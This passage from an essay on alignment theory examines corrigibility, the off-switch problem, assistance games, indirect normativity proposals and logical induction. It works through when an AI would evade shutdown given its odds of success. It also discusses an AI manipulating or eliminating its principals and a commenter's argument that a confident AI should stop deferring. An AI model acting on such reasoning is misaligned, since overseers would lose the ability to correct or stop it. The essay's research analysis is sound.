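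This is consistent with updating correctly on evidence. A reasoner who updates correctly can never predict which way its own beliefs will move, because if it could, it would have moved them already. The AI obeys that rule, since it now gives U₂ a probability of 0.5 and expects that probability to become 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, which averages 0.5. But in both cases it will know the true function and score 1 by acting on it, before subtracting the cost. It can therefore foresee that it will have no use for the humans' better knowledge by then, even though it cannot foresee what it will want to do.

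Whether the AI actually resists also depends on its chances. Say that an attempt to evade shutdown succeeds with probability s, and that a failed attempt leaves the humans in charge but lowers the final score by d. Trying is then better than complying if

s(0.4 − c) > (1 − s)d.

If c and d are both 0.1, the AI tries once its chance of success exceeds one in four. With worse odds, it complies for now. Good behaviour from a weak system of this kind is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goals would behave.

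### Human behaviour as evidence

Yudkowsky considered trying to save deference by building an AI that believes it cannot learn which function is true, and found a dilemma. The AI is willing to shut down because it thinks humans would act differently if U₂ were true than if U₃ were true, but it can observe that difference and learn from it.

In this example, leaving things to humans can be worth more than the AI's best guess only if the humans act differently in the two worlds. If they acted the same way in both, they would bring about the same outcome in each. A more capable AI could also bring about that outcome, and no outcome within its reach averages more than 0.5 across the two functions. The humans therefore could not average 0.6.

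Uncertainty that has nothing to do with human behaviour, and that no observation could reduce, would also give the AI no reason to listen to anyone. The AI would be in the same position as the agent whose coin was destroyed.

The dilemma does not account for timing. The programmers at the button may know only that something is wrong, and they might need years of argument to work out what they do want. Until then they would act the same way whether U₂ or U₃ were true, so the AI could not yet learn the answer from their behaviour. It would have to wait and watch them deliberate, or else predict what they would conclude.

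### What the AI takes a person to be

How much an AI could learn by watching a person or predicting her depends on its model of her. An early analysis from 2015 tried several models, all of which assume an idealised human who, like Alexei with his video game, knows every consequence of what she knows. The models differ in whether she is certain of her own values and whether the AI can look inside her head or only observe her from outside.

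In the first case, a person knows her utility function and knows about the AI, which sees only her actions. She wants the AI to succeed, so she tells it her values as efficiently as possible, for instance by writing them as a computer program, and the AI learns them all from one message. Real people cannot write such a program, and if they could, nobody would need an AI that learns values.

If she does not know about the AI, it has to infer her values from her ordinary life, much as economists infer preferences from what people buy. This is slow, so the AI gains by arranging situations that reveal more. It might confront her with a real trolley problem, in which she can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person. The AI treats her as an instrument for measuring morality and tries to get better readings from her. Nothing in this model gives it a reason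 to obey her, and she cannot try to stop it because she does not know it exists.

An AI can learn faster if it can examine her brain, taking it apart if necessary, and predict what she would do in a great many situations. After that, it no longer needs to observe her.

The person may instead be unsure of her own values. If she has no way to find out more, she acts on a weighted average of the possibilities, and the AI can treat that average as her utility function. If she learns more through moral intuitions that come to her over the years, an AI that sees only her behaviour has a lasting reason to keep her alive, listen to her, and steer her into situations that will provoke the next intuition. An AI that can inspect her brain can predict her intuitions.

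A last variation drops the assumption that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. She leaves the difficult mathematics to the AI, and might even write her values as an expression containing numbers nobody has calculated. But she would first have to turn the question of what she values into a mathematical one, which is hardly easier than writing the program.

In these models, the AI has a motive to preserve a person only when it cannot inspect her mind directly and can still learn something from her. Even then, the motive falls short of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues describe it, which also requires that the agent not manipulate its programmers. In each model, the AI ends up with the right values only if its method of inferring them was right from the start, because nobody can correct that method.

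### Alice, who is unsure, and Bob, who is not

Perhaps people are harder to understand than this. Suppose Alice, whose hotels Rob books, is choosing between a charity for people and a charity for animals. She thinks it 60% likely that only the welfare of people matters and 40% likely that only the welfare of animals does. Under the first view, a donation to the charity for people is worth 10 and a donation to the other is worth 0. Under the second, these values are reversed. On average, donating to the charity for people is worth 6 to her and donating to the charity for animals is worth 4, so she gives to the charity for people.

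Bob has no such doubts. He cares about both kinds of welfare and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so he also values the first donation at 6 and the second at 4. He will make the same choice as Alice here and in every other decision, as long as neither of them learns anything new.

Helping Alice and Bob well could require quite different actions. If Rob found a conclusive argument that animals are what matter, he should send Alice's donation to the animals, because that would then be worth 10 to her and a donation to people would be worth 0. Bob's donation should stay where it is. If Rob has only watched their choices, he cannot tell which of them he is working for. He may take Alice for Bob, conclude that he has learned all her values, and stop listening to her while she is still undecided.

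Paul Christiano argued that a capable enough AI would get past this obstacle. Alice and Bob would respond differently to a moral argument, so something in their brains must differ. Anything the AI learns about Alice's brain helps it predict her response, and a good enough reasoner could get some information even from the way she eats breakfast. More simply, the AI could give Alice the argument and see what she did, or notice that she looks for such arguments, which Bob has no reason to do. The example excludes these simpler methods only by stipulating that Alice learns nothing and is not trying to.

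The reply changes the AI's task from finding a goal that fits Alice's choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does, to modeling her as a physical system and predicting what she would do in circumstances she has never met. This could distinguish her from Bob, but the AI would also need a rule for which of her predicted reactions count as evidence of her values. An argument might persuade her because it is sound or because she was tired when she heard it, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether both reactions count.

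### A complete record leaves a calculation

If the AI's model of Alice becomes complete, its remaining uncertainty changes in kind. In the notation V = f(e), let e be a record of Alice's brain detailed enough to determine how she would react to anything, and let f be a rule that takes V to be whatever she would endorse after hearing every relevant argument. Before it has the record, the AI is unsure both of e and of what f would return. Once it has the record, its probability for any set of values v depends only on the unfinished calculation:

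P(V = v) = P(f(e) = v | e).

The AI may still give even odds to people and to animals. But no further fact about Alice would help, because everything she would ever say in reply to those arguments already follows from the record. The AI lacks the result of a calculation, as it might lack the 87,653rd digit of pi. It could still get that result by asking Alice to hear the arguments and report her conclusion, just as it could look up the digit. How much her answer would then matter to the AI is a separate question, but she would no longer be the only source.

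In the scoring example, the cost of learning would become the cost of computing, so an AI that had the record would defer only if finishing the calculation cost it more than 0.4.

Real brains are noisy, and a record might miss something that matters, so an AI could have reason to consult the living person. That reason weakens as records improve.

One goal of this type is for an AI to come to want whatever its principal, the person it works for, wants. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, concluded that an AI with this goal may wipe out humanity if it gets the chance, provided it saves the principal's brain state first. It could then take its time working out what the principal wanted, with nobody left to interfere. The AI needs nothing else from humans, and they are a threat to its goal because if they shut it down, it will never come to want what the principal wants.

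The outcome depends heavily on how the goal is worded. Harms's AI cares about its own future state of mind, and the principal's death would not interfere with that. The robot in an assistance game shares the human's reward, and even before any long calculation it has every reason to suspect that she would rather not die, since few human preferences are more obvious. Harms thought that an AI that wants to help the principal get what she wants would not immediately wipe out humanity either, because doing so might go against her desires. He expected it to fail differently, by changing her until her desires are easy to satisfy. He called both goals fragile and probably lethal in practice.

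He made a related point about an AI that uses tiny machines in a person's brain to read her innermost desires and arranges the world to suit them. If the AI is confident that it knows better than she does, it will not shut down when she tells it to, because it judges that shutting down is a bad way to get her what she wants.

### Whether the end of deference is a failure

Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that developed assistance games, does not think any of this counts against the approach. Astral Codex Ten published his objections alongside Yudkowsky's answers.

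Russell's first objection is that the AI remains uncertain about what people want. In his picture it begins with weak beliefs and converges only gradually, and meanwhile it chooses cautious actions, asks permission and keeps observing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as writing that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty" about human preferences. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop exploring without complete certainty. It stops once it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its doubts, or once that evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering. The arithmetic above supports him, since the AI there prefers acting on its own best guess to shutting down when it is 60% confident.

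Russell also treated the sixth policy, "do nothing, keep observing", as an action that the AI could announce and submit for approval. If the AI is certain the human would allow it, asking first has the same result as going ahead. If it isn't certain, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask. Russell had no objection to observing that is sure to do no harm.

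The AI has reason to defer as long as it regards a refusal as good evidence about what people value. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers go to the button because they think the AI's whole list of candidates is wrong, and the AI cannot consider that possibility. By every function on its list, being allowed to learn is worth 0.9, after a loss of 0.1 from the learning itself, and shutting down is worth 0.6. The AI therefore takes a refusal as human error, and a confident AI has little reason to defer to a human who makes errors.

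So the argument depends on the list of possible goals the AI starts with, as Russell said. He thought an AI could end up certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero, which has little to do with off switches. It is easy to describe a starting point that avoids this, such as one that gives some probability to every function a computer program could express, but building an agent that can reason with it may be intractably hard. Yudkowsky fears that any rule anyone now knows how to state will, after all the evidence is in, settle on an average far from what people truly value.

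Russell and Astral Codex Ten also disagree about small errors. Russell supposed that the designers had ruled out the true function but included one close enough to give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, which he pointed out would probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided. Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI whose learned goal is 0.1% off has the same reason to resist shutdown as one whose goal is absurd. Both can be right, because they measure the error differently. Russell's 0.1% is a loss in the final outcome. A function that leaves out one of a thousand things people care about could also be called 99.9% correct, but an AI that maximised it might sacrifice the missing thing entirely.

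Arbital lists circumstances in which a small mismatch need not lead to conflict at all:

- The best reachable outcome is the same under both functions, although they disagree about lesser ones.
- The AI has a limited task and no interest in the rest of the world.
- The AI expects its result to be good enough for people that they won't fight it.
- Fighting would lose the AI more than the small difference is worth to it.

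If the AI's list of hypotheses contains the truth, some researchers think the end of deference is no loss. The AI refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people's values better by staying on, and if it is right, stopping it would leave people worse off. Rohin Shah called this state "aligned but not corrigible", and Yudkowsky does not dispute that it would be a good one. He wrote that if designers knew how to write such a starting point, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They could even make it careful just by informing it of true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait another month. In the discussion of his own post, Michael Cohen added the condition that the agent must already have a pretty good grasp of the true function by the time it stops learning much. A reply relaxed this a little with the example of a household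 robot, which needn't find the best possible cleaning schedule so long as it cleans fairly regularly.

But designers want corrigibility mainly for cases where they got the starting point wrong. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, describes how engineers would hope to reach a safe design by testing a system, finding and understanding its problems, and designing fixes. An incorrigible system generally has incentives to interfere with this process. Some who doubt the value of assistance games add that if a starting point is good enough to learn human values, a system with no power to act could do the learning, and people could inspect the result before giving it to an agent.

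Roger Dearnaley argued the opposite in a comment on that post. He thinks an agent that has learned what people value will do at least as well as their corrections would, and will know this, so it will rightly stop treating people as an authority while still treating them as a source of data. He compares deference to training wheels for an AI that still makes mistakes, and he wants it to fade as it becomes less necessary. He argued that if anyone could redirect a very capable AI at any time, it would be open to control by any criminal, dictator or two-year-old who got hold of it. He also argued that a rational agent cannot let people change its mind without limit.

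Dearnaley denied that such an agent stops responding to correction. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would soon revise their beliefs about it, and he argued that a good reasoner would do the same about human values. He estimated that this would take about 30 bits of evidence, equivalent to seeing an event that had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. An agent that saw such evidence should suspect that it had overlooked a possibility and start forming new hypotheses.

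A person's "stop" rarely provides that much evidence, because people also say "stop" for bad reasons. An AI might consider U₂ a billion times likelier than U₃. It might also believe that the programmers are sure to press the stop button if U₃ is true, but will still press it once in a thousand times, out of fear or by mistake, if U₂ is true. When they press it, the odds in favor of U₂ fall from a billion to one to a million to one, and the AI carries on. Pressing again adds little, because the same fear or mistake is probably still there. To provide 30 bits of evidence, the programmers would have to do something that people almost never do by mistake.

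The new hypotheses may also be about e, the facts about people, rather than f, the rule for turning those facts into values. An open-minded AI can keep improving its account of e for as long as the facts keep surprising it. It has no comparable reason to revise f, because it uses f to decide what the facts mean for its goal. An agent could therefore be a flexible scientist about everything in the world, human psychology included, and still apply a fixed f. Dearnaley thought an agent that gives any possibility a probability of exactly zero would be too poor a scientist to be dangerous, but that doesn't rule out this kind of agent.

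An AI would still have some reasons to defer to a person even if it knew her values perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted one in a footnote to "The Off-Switch Game". A robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack some fact about the world that she knows, and so may choose an action that she can see will end in disaster. This reason to defer also disappears once the robot learns the fact.

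A more durable reason to defer could come from the content of the values. People want an AI to listen to them as well as to produce certain results, and a capable AI should have little trouble learning that they prefer this to being taken apart to find out what they would have said. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies this idea to formal models of shutdown. An agent may be indifferent between a history in which someone presses its shutdown button and one in which it prevents the press, if everything afterwards is the same. But once a person has asked it to shut down, an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is no longer indifferent, because preventing the press would defy her.

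In the scoring example, let r be what the AI loses by defying a request. Evading shutdown in order to learn is then worth 1 − c − r, and the AI complies if r is greater than 0.4 − c, which is 0.3 when c is 0.1. Such an agent keeps obeying after it has learned everything, because obeying is part of what it learned. But it obeys only while the expected gain from disobeying stays below r, and a very capable AI may expect to gain a great deal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes preferences that give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so no other gain could outweigh one. Under either scheme, an agent that is averse only to defying orders could still act early to prevent anyone from giving one.

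## Values as the output of a procedure nobody has run

An AI with a complete record of Alice's brain would still have to work out what she would endorse after hearing every relevant argument. Indirect normativity defines an AI's values as the output of such a calculation, and the AI reasons about that output without waiting for anyone to run the procedure. The main proposals differ in whose judgment the procedure starts from and how that judgment develops.

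### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A would not really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen with that knowledge.

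One fact is enough to work out Fred's volition about the boxes, but a question such as what the code of a powerful AI should look like would take him years of hypothetical education, which might make him a very different person. So Yudkowsky separates the knowledge that goes in, such as a readout of Fred's brain and the location of the diamond, from the process that turns it into a volition, which he calls the dynamic. In the notation V = f(e), V is the volition, e is the knowledge and f is the dynamic. He describes the dynamic only as "something complicated". He also warns that a name guarantees nothing, since someone could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves.

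Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish under four conditions:

- They know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His mind shows that he simply hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
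- They have grown up together, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

The AI then acts only where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

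Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a volition is. Whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on something random, on a fact the AI doesn't know, or on a calculation too large to carry out, and spread covers all of these. When there is too much spread, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. The designers have to add this rule themselves, because uncertainty alone would not stop an agent that maximised the expected value of V from guessing whenever that had a higher expected value than waiting.

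Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends this goal only to people extremely confident they can align an AI on complicated targets, which rules it out for a first attempt.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues for specifying an AI's values indirectly. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and any theory designers wrote into an AI would probably be wrong too. Bostrom also considers goals defined in terms of morality itself. Designers could tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it find out what that is, or tell it to follow humanity's extrapolated volition as long as it does nothing morally impermissible. But philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist and whether an AI could discover them by thinking, as it could discover a digit of pi.

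### One person with centuries to think

Yudkowsky left the dynamic unspecified. In 2012 Christiano tried to define a goal precisely enough that a computer could calculate it, given an absurd amount of time. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a later critique, he first specifies a mathematical model of a single human brain, then an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with. The environment also gives the person powerful computers, so she could build tools or better reasoners to help her.

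The critique compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition takes one line, but n has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits and nobody will ever write it out. Even without calculating n, we can use the prime number theorem to estimate its size to within a tiny fraction of a percent, but nobody can do better than a one-in-ten guess at its last digit. Supporters of the construction hope that an AI could similarly know the broad outlines of the person's conclusions without knowing the details.

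Designers can define an AI's values as the output of a procedure without running it. The definition need only be correct, and a team that is short of time may find it easier to describe centuries of reflection than to do the reflecting. One early critic thought it superficial to hand a problem to imaginary people running on imaginary hardware, and compared it to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on it. The critic thought the designers might as well solve the problem themselves. The comparison leaves out that the designers don't have to create the people or the hardware.

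One commenter worried about who is chosen to do the reflection, since a village fool would fail at it, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent human would not.

Another worry was that the AI could influence the imaginary person. Christiano's procedure returns a single number, the utility of whatever actually happens, so her reflection has to take into account what the AI does. If she tries to predict the AI, it could choose its behaviour to lead her to a definition of the good that is easy to satisfy. A cautious design would have the procedure take no input and run without any model of the AI. But she might later decide that she understood enough to drop that precaution, and nothing in the definition would stop her.

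### Pointing at data instead of a brain

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) refers to a real event, which avoids the difficulty of writing down a model of a brain. A person receives a question and some time later writes an answer, both stored as data. The AI's goal depends on the answer the person would have given to a different question. One hypothetical answer can serve as the next hypothetical question, so a single real interval can support reflection of any length.

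Leake and Persson wrote this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. One difficulty is specifying which pattern in a complete mathematical description of the universe is the question. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, an index of posts about the proposal, has a separate heading for this "blob location problem".

Orthogonal, the research organisation behind the proposal, has a plan with two parts. The first is a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate. The second is an AI that takes a formal goal as input and acts to achieve it. This would need a different kind of AI from those developers now produce by training, because training offers no obvious place to insert a formal goal.

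In a comment on the plan, Orthogonal defended QACI as an easier target than something that sounds much simpler, such as making as many diamonds as possible. The designers of a diamond maximiser would have to define a diamond in terms that survive any change in our understanding of physics, but QACI only has to pick out data with a causal connection to a person. The drawback is that everything depends on that person's values. If the person in the interval wanted nothing but diamonds, the AI would make diamonds.

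Other designers replace the reflection with a theory of what values are. The code for a proposal called MetaEthical.AI takes models of several brains, identifies the decision algorithm each one carries out, and maps each brain to the values of its "rational self". A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's version because it takes fewer sides in disputes about the nature of morality. The commenter also doubted that a person has fundamental norms definite enough to determine her moral views, which seem to depend heavily on her surroundings and on what earns status there. A long reflection has a similar difficulty, because its designers have to choose the surroundings in which it takes place.

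### Maximising a limit

Skalse and Shovelain give a general form for proposals like these. They start with the problem of which version of its utility function an AI should use to judge its plans when that function changes over time. Suppose a plan would replace the AI's current function, U₁, with a new one, U₂. If the AI judges the plan by U₁, it will resist being changed. If it judges the plan by U₂, it can do very well by giving itself a function that any outcome satisfies, a failure known as wireheading.

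Their proposal is to define a process P that produces a sequence of utility functions, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. In their example, each round of P works as follows:

1. P takes in one proposed utility function and a set of notes.
2. It runs several simulated human brains for a number of years of their own time. They can talk to one another and consult a copy of the internet, and their task is to work out what humans prefer.
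3. At the end, they put forward their best guess at the function and leave notes for their successors.
4. The next round starts from that guess and those notes.

Suppose the sequence settles down to a limit in the ordinary mathematical sense:

U∞ = lim Uᵢ as i → ∞.

The AI's goal is to maximise U∞. It never has to choose between an old function and a new one, because U∞ stays the same and only the AI's estimate of it changes. P only serves to define U∞, so nobody ever has to run it. The AI may run part of P if that helps, but it can also use any other method to learn what the limit is.

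Suppose an AI with this goal thinks draining a wetland is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 under U∞. Draining it now is worth −5 on average. Waiting until further computing settles the question, then draining only if the value is 10, is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus any loss from the delay. If the AI becomes 90% sure the value is 10, draining now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 before subtracting that loss, so it still waits if the delay loses less than 2. At 99%, the gain from waiting falls to 0.2. This fits Skalse and Shovelain's expectation that the AI would keep its options open until it was very confident about U∞.

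They also expect the AI to look for information about U∞, but not by means that are bad according to U∞, such as a cruel experiment. The experiment's harm counts against it under the same function it is meant to reveal. This protection is only as good as the AI's current guess at U∞, so it is weakest early on, when the AI has the most to learn.

Even if a sequence has a limit, any finite number of its terms may give little information about that limit. A sequence may stay near 0.3 for a billion rounds and then move to 0.9. A commenter on Skalse and Shovelain's post pointed out that an AI which can't tell roughly where the sequence is heading could be paralysed, because U∞ might be anything. A known rate of convergence would solve this. If round i + 1 never differs from round i by more than 1/2ⁱ, for example, then Uᵢ is within 2/2ⁱ of the limit, and after ten rounds the AI knows U∞ to within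 about 0.002. Nobody knows of such a rate for a committee of simulated humans arguing about ethics, and it isn't obvious that their guesses would converge at all.

The same commenter thought that the hardest part of the problem was now designing P, which still has to converge to human values. Skalse and Shovelain accept that someone must supply P, but they expect this to be much easier than writing a practical method for learning values from behaviour, because P can be arbitrarily slow and inefficient. They list other weaknesses. P must contain all the information it needs from the start, so it fails if the answer depends on an undiscovered fact about the brain. They think the approach needs a fairly intelligent AI and could not be used as it stands with a present-day learning system. Maximising the limit of a sequence that nobody has computed also requires a good method for handling logical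 uncertainty.

### Knowing the program without knowing the output

Under the ordinary laws of probability, an AI that knows both f and e cannot be uncertain about V, but real reasoners can be. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda, illustrates this with a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two exit chutes. A person could study the whole machine and still be unsure where the ball will come out.

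An AI that values the output of a procedure is in that person's position. The machine is f, the ball is e, and the exit chute is V. The AI needs to estimate the probability that the ball comes out on the left, even though the outcome is already determined.

One approach is to let the reasoner consider outcomes that are in fact impossible. She considers both the ball going left and the ball going right, although one contradicts the design of the machine, until she finds the contradiction and rules that one out. Soares and Fallenstein explain how researchers make this precise for statements of logic. Each possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every statement without contradiction, and the reasoner spreads her probability over all such assignments. A reasoner with limited computing power would work with assignments in which she has not yet found a contradiction.

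This conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Embedded Agency* explains that if a system of axioms is rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic, no computer program can produce probabilities that fit all of its consequences. So any real reasoner's probabilities must be inconsistent with some of the mathematics it accepts. This would be tolerable if the inconsistencies shrank as the reasoner proved more theorems and updated on each, but its beliefs can instead swing back and forth forever.

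Suppose a reasoner thinks the 87,653rd digit of pi is equally likely to be even or odd. Let B be an unrelated theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved and considers 50% likely whatever the digit is. Because B is a theorem, so is "if the digit is even, then B". If the reasoner proves this conditional before it proves B, it must rule out the case in which the digit is even and B is false, to which it had assigned a probability of one quarter. Its probability that the digit is even then falls from one half to 0.25/0.75, or one third, although it has learned nothing about pi.

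Proving ten theorems of the form "if the digit is even, then B", each with a different B, would lower the probability of an even digit to below one in a thousand. Proving another ten of the form "if the digit is odd, then C" would bring it back to a half. The reasoner can always prove more such theorems, so the probability it assigns depends on the order in which it happens to prove unrelated things. An AI that updated this way on statements about its own values could change its goals drastically for no good reason.

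A better choice of starting probabilities might avoid such swings, but researchers struggled to find one. Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of probabilities in 2013, but that Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program can approximate it. Two other proposals existed by 2014, but neither was fully satisfactory.

The usual defence of the laws of probability had also stopped working. The defence is that someone who breaks those laws can be led into a series of bets that loses money however things turn out. But anyone who has proved a statement that you haven't can do this to you by offering bets on it. By that standard, every bounded reasoner is irrational. *Embedded Agency* describes the way forward as weakening the standard, so that a reasoner only has to withstand bets that an opponent could work out quickly.

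### A market in unproven statements

Garrabrant and colleagues turned the weaker standard into a definition in their 2016 paper on logical induction. They imagine a market in which people trade shares in mathematical statements. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. Each day, a theorem prover settles a few more statements.

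The traders are computer programs that each take the day's prices as input and output what to buy and sell. The definition considers only efficient traders, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed. A trader's holdings may have several possible values, depending on how the unsettled statements turn out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

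Suppose the price of "even" is 0.7 and the price of "odd" is 0.5. A trader can sell one share of each for 1.2 and will have to pay out exactly 1, so it gains 0.2 without risk. If the market kept making mistakes like this about one digit after another, the trader's gains would have no limit. The prices must therefore come to add up to 1. Other mistakes disappear for the same reason:

- Suppose a simple program can list statements that are all theorems, though their proofs are very long. A trader that buys each one while it is cheap would profit without limit. So the market learns to give such statements prices close to 1, often long before the theorem prover reaches them.
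- Suppose no efficient program can predict whether far-off digits of pi are even any better than by guessing. Then the price of "even" for those digits approaches 0.5.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by giving an algorithm that sets its prices. The algorithm goes through all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and pools their orders. It then searches for prices at which the pool could gain at most a tiny amount, however the open statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the definition requires each trader's orders to vary smoothly with the prices.

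An AI whose goal is defined by a procedure it has never run can use market prices to estimate a plan's expected utility. Suppose the procedure gives the plan a utility between 0 and 1. The AI looks up the prices of the claims that this utility is above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the prices are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their average, 0.6, is a rough expected utility. More thresholds give a more exact figure. The AI can then compare plans by their expected utilities.

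All the guarantees concern the long run. A market that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a million days of bad prices. So an AI can't use the criterion to measure how far off its probabilities are today.

The guarantees are also more useful for long series of similar questions than for a single one. A market can learn about the digits of pi because it receives the answers to many earlier questions of the same type. A centuries-long reflection produces a single answer, with no earlier results to learn from. An AI could practise on smaller questions, such as what simulated people conclude after an afternoon of reflection, but the theorem doesn't establish how well this practice would carry over.

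If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the question is never answered. Claims about Skalse and Shovelain's limit may be especially likely to have this problem, because where an infinite sequence ends up depends on infinitely many steps, and no finite amount of running P can settle it. An AI whose U∞ depended on such a statement would have no reason to ask anyone about it, like the agent whose coin was destroyed.

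### Whether the AI can say anything about the answer

When Christiano's proposal appeared, a reader objected that even with good probabilities, an AI might be unable to draw useful conclusions about so abstract a goal.

The reply is that people already reason about the procedure without running it. Anyone who reads Christiano's definition can predict that a decent person who thought for centuries would be very unlikely to want everyone turned into paperclips. An AI as intelligent as we are can predict this too. It only has to understand roughly what the definition is for, and it could learn more about what the definition implies by watching people or asking them. The argument assumes that the procedure works for the reasons its designers believe it does.

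It also assumes that the AI can connect a mathematical object with the world around it. Part of Christiano's definition is a huge collection of numbers that describes a brain. To make much progress in predicting what the calculation would return, the AI has to recognise that these numbers describe a creature like its programmers, so that it can use everything it learns about people. It then settles a logical question by observation, as someone does by looking up a digit of pi.

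Letting an AI infer mathematical facts from its surroundings may have side effects. One way to do this is to have it assume that the world is the output of a computer program, with simpler programs more likely. An AI that reasons like this might conclude that it lives in a simulation, whose makers could have peculiar motives, and draw quite different conclusions about its goal. Supporters hoped that a better theory of decision-making would remove the problem.

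Predicting the output may also be harder than the reply suggests, in which case the AI would have to run the procedure. One commenter feared that it would then use up the universe for computing power. An AI that already suspects the person in the calculation would object to this has the same reason not to do it that Skalse and Shovelain's AI has to avoid cruel experiments. Again, the AI needs a reasonable guess at the answer before it starts computing.

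Supporters disagreed with more cautious writers about what happens while the AI is still weak. One commenter argued that designers could put the goal directly into a self-improving AI that starts on weak hardware, since the AI only needs to reason about the procedure's likely output. Skalse and Shovelain do not know how to use their approach with an AI that starts below the necessary level of intelligence and grows past it. The commenter is right that the AI need not run the procedure, but something else will determine its behaviour until it can understand its goal.

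Christiano came to share part of this worry. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), his report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, contains a new definition of utility. When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 definition, Christiano said his main concern was that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about something so abstract. A lesser concern was that the people in the old procedure lived in conditions very unlike real ones, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

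Under the new definition, a person today passes the judgment to a person in some possible future, whom the AI is protecting and who is better placed to judge. That person may pass it on again, and the last person in the chain decides. The AI then has to predict how people will behave and how the future will go, and any AI capable of seizing power should already be good at both.

In the notation V = f(e), this moves much of the AI's uncertainty from f to e. The AI can rely on its ordinary knowledge of the people around it instead of predicting the outcome of a vast calculation. But most of the people in the chain will never exist, so the AI can't check its predictions about them by waiting to see what they say.

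The same reader objected that a chain of this kind could lead to a future the AI considers very improbable. The reader argued that an AI needs to predict only likely futures to gain power, and might be bad at predicting strange ones. Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who will live in the world the AI brings about, and that the AI would reason about them only in general terms, without predicting their exact words.

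Christiano was less confident that those people would answer honestly. Ideally, each of them would say only what they wanted for their own future, without knowing whether their AI had put them in a good position to get it. If the AI could not satisfy them, it would act differently now, and a different future would come about. But one of these people might become wise enough to see that the AI had made a serious mistake early on. Reporting the mistake would mean asking for a different past, in which they would probably never have been born. Christiano did not think the strongest version of the scheme could work, and he said it was not clear how to deal with people who preferred to keep quiet.

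## What a human objection tells an agent that holds the procedure

Suppose an AI has the full text of the procedure that defines its values, along with every fact the procedure uses. It announces a plan, and a person tells it to stop. Whether her objection gives the AI a reason to stop depends on how much the AI can compute.

### An agent with unlimited computing

The AI that decides what to do with the town's empty plot has every ballot and a fixed rule for ranking the forty uses. If it could compute without limit, it would know the winning ordering as soon as the last ballot came in. Suppose the fountain comes first, and a resident tells the AI that this can't be what the rule recommends.

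The AI already gives probability 1 to the ordering with the fountain on top. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(V = v | remark) = P(remark | V = v) · P(V = v) / P(remark).

If P(V = v) is 1, then P(remark) equals P(remark | V = v), so the two cancel in Bayes' theorem and P(V = v | remark) is also 1. If P(V = v) is 0, then P(V = v | remark) is also 0. The same would be true if every resident in town made the remark.

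A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but a forecaster who has already measured the air pressure learns nothing more by looking at the barometer. Statisticians say that the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. For an agent that has drawn every conclusion from the facts e, those facts screen off a human remark h from the agent's values in the same way:

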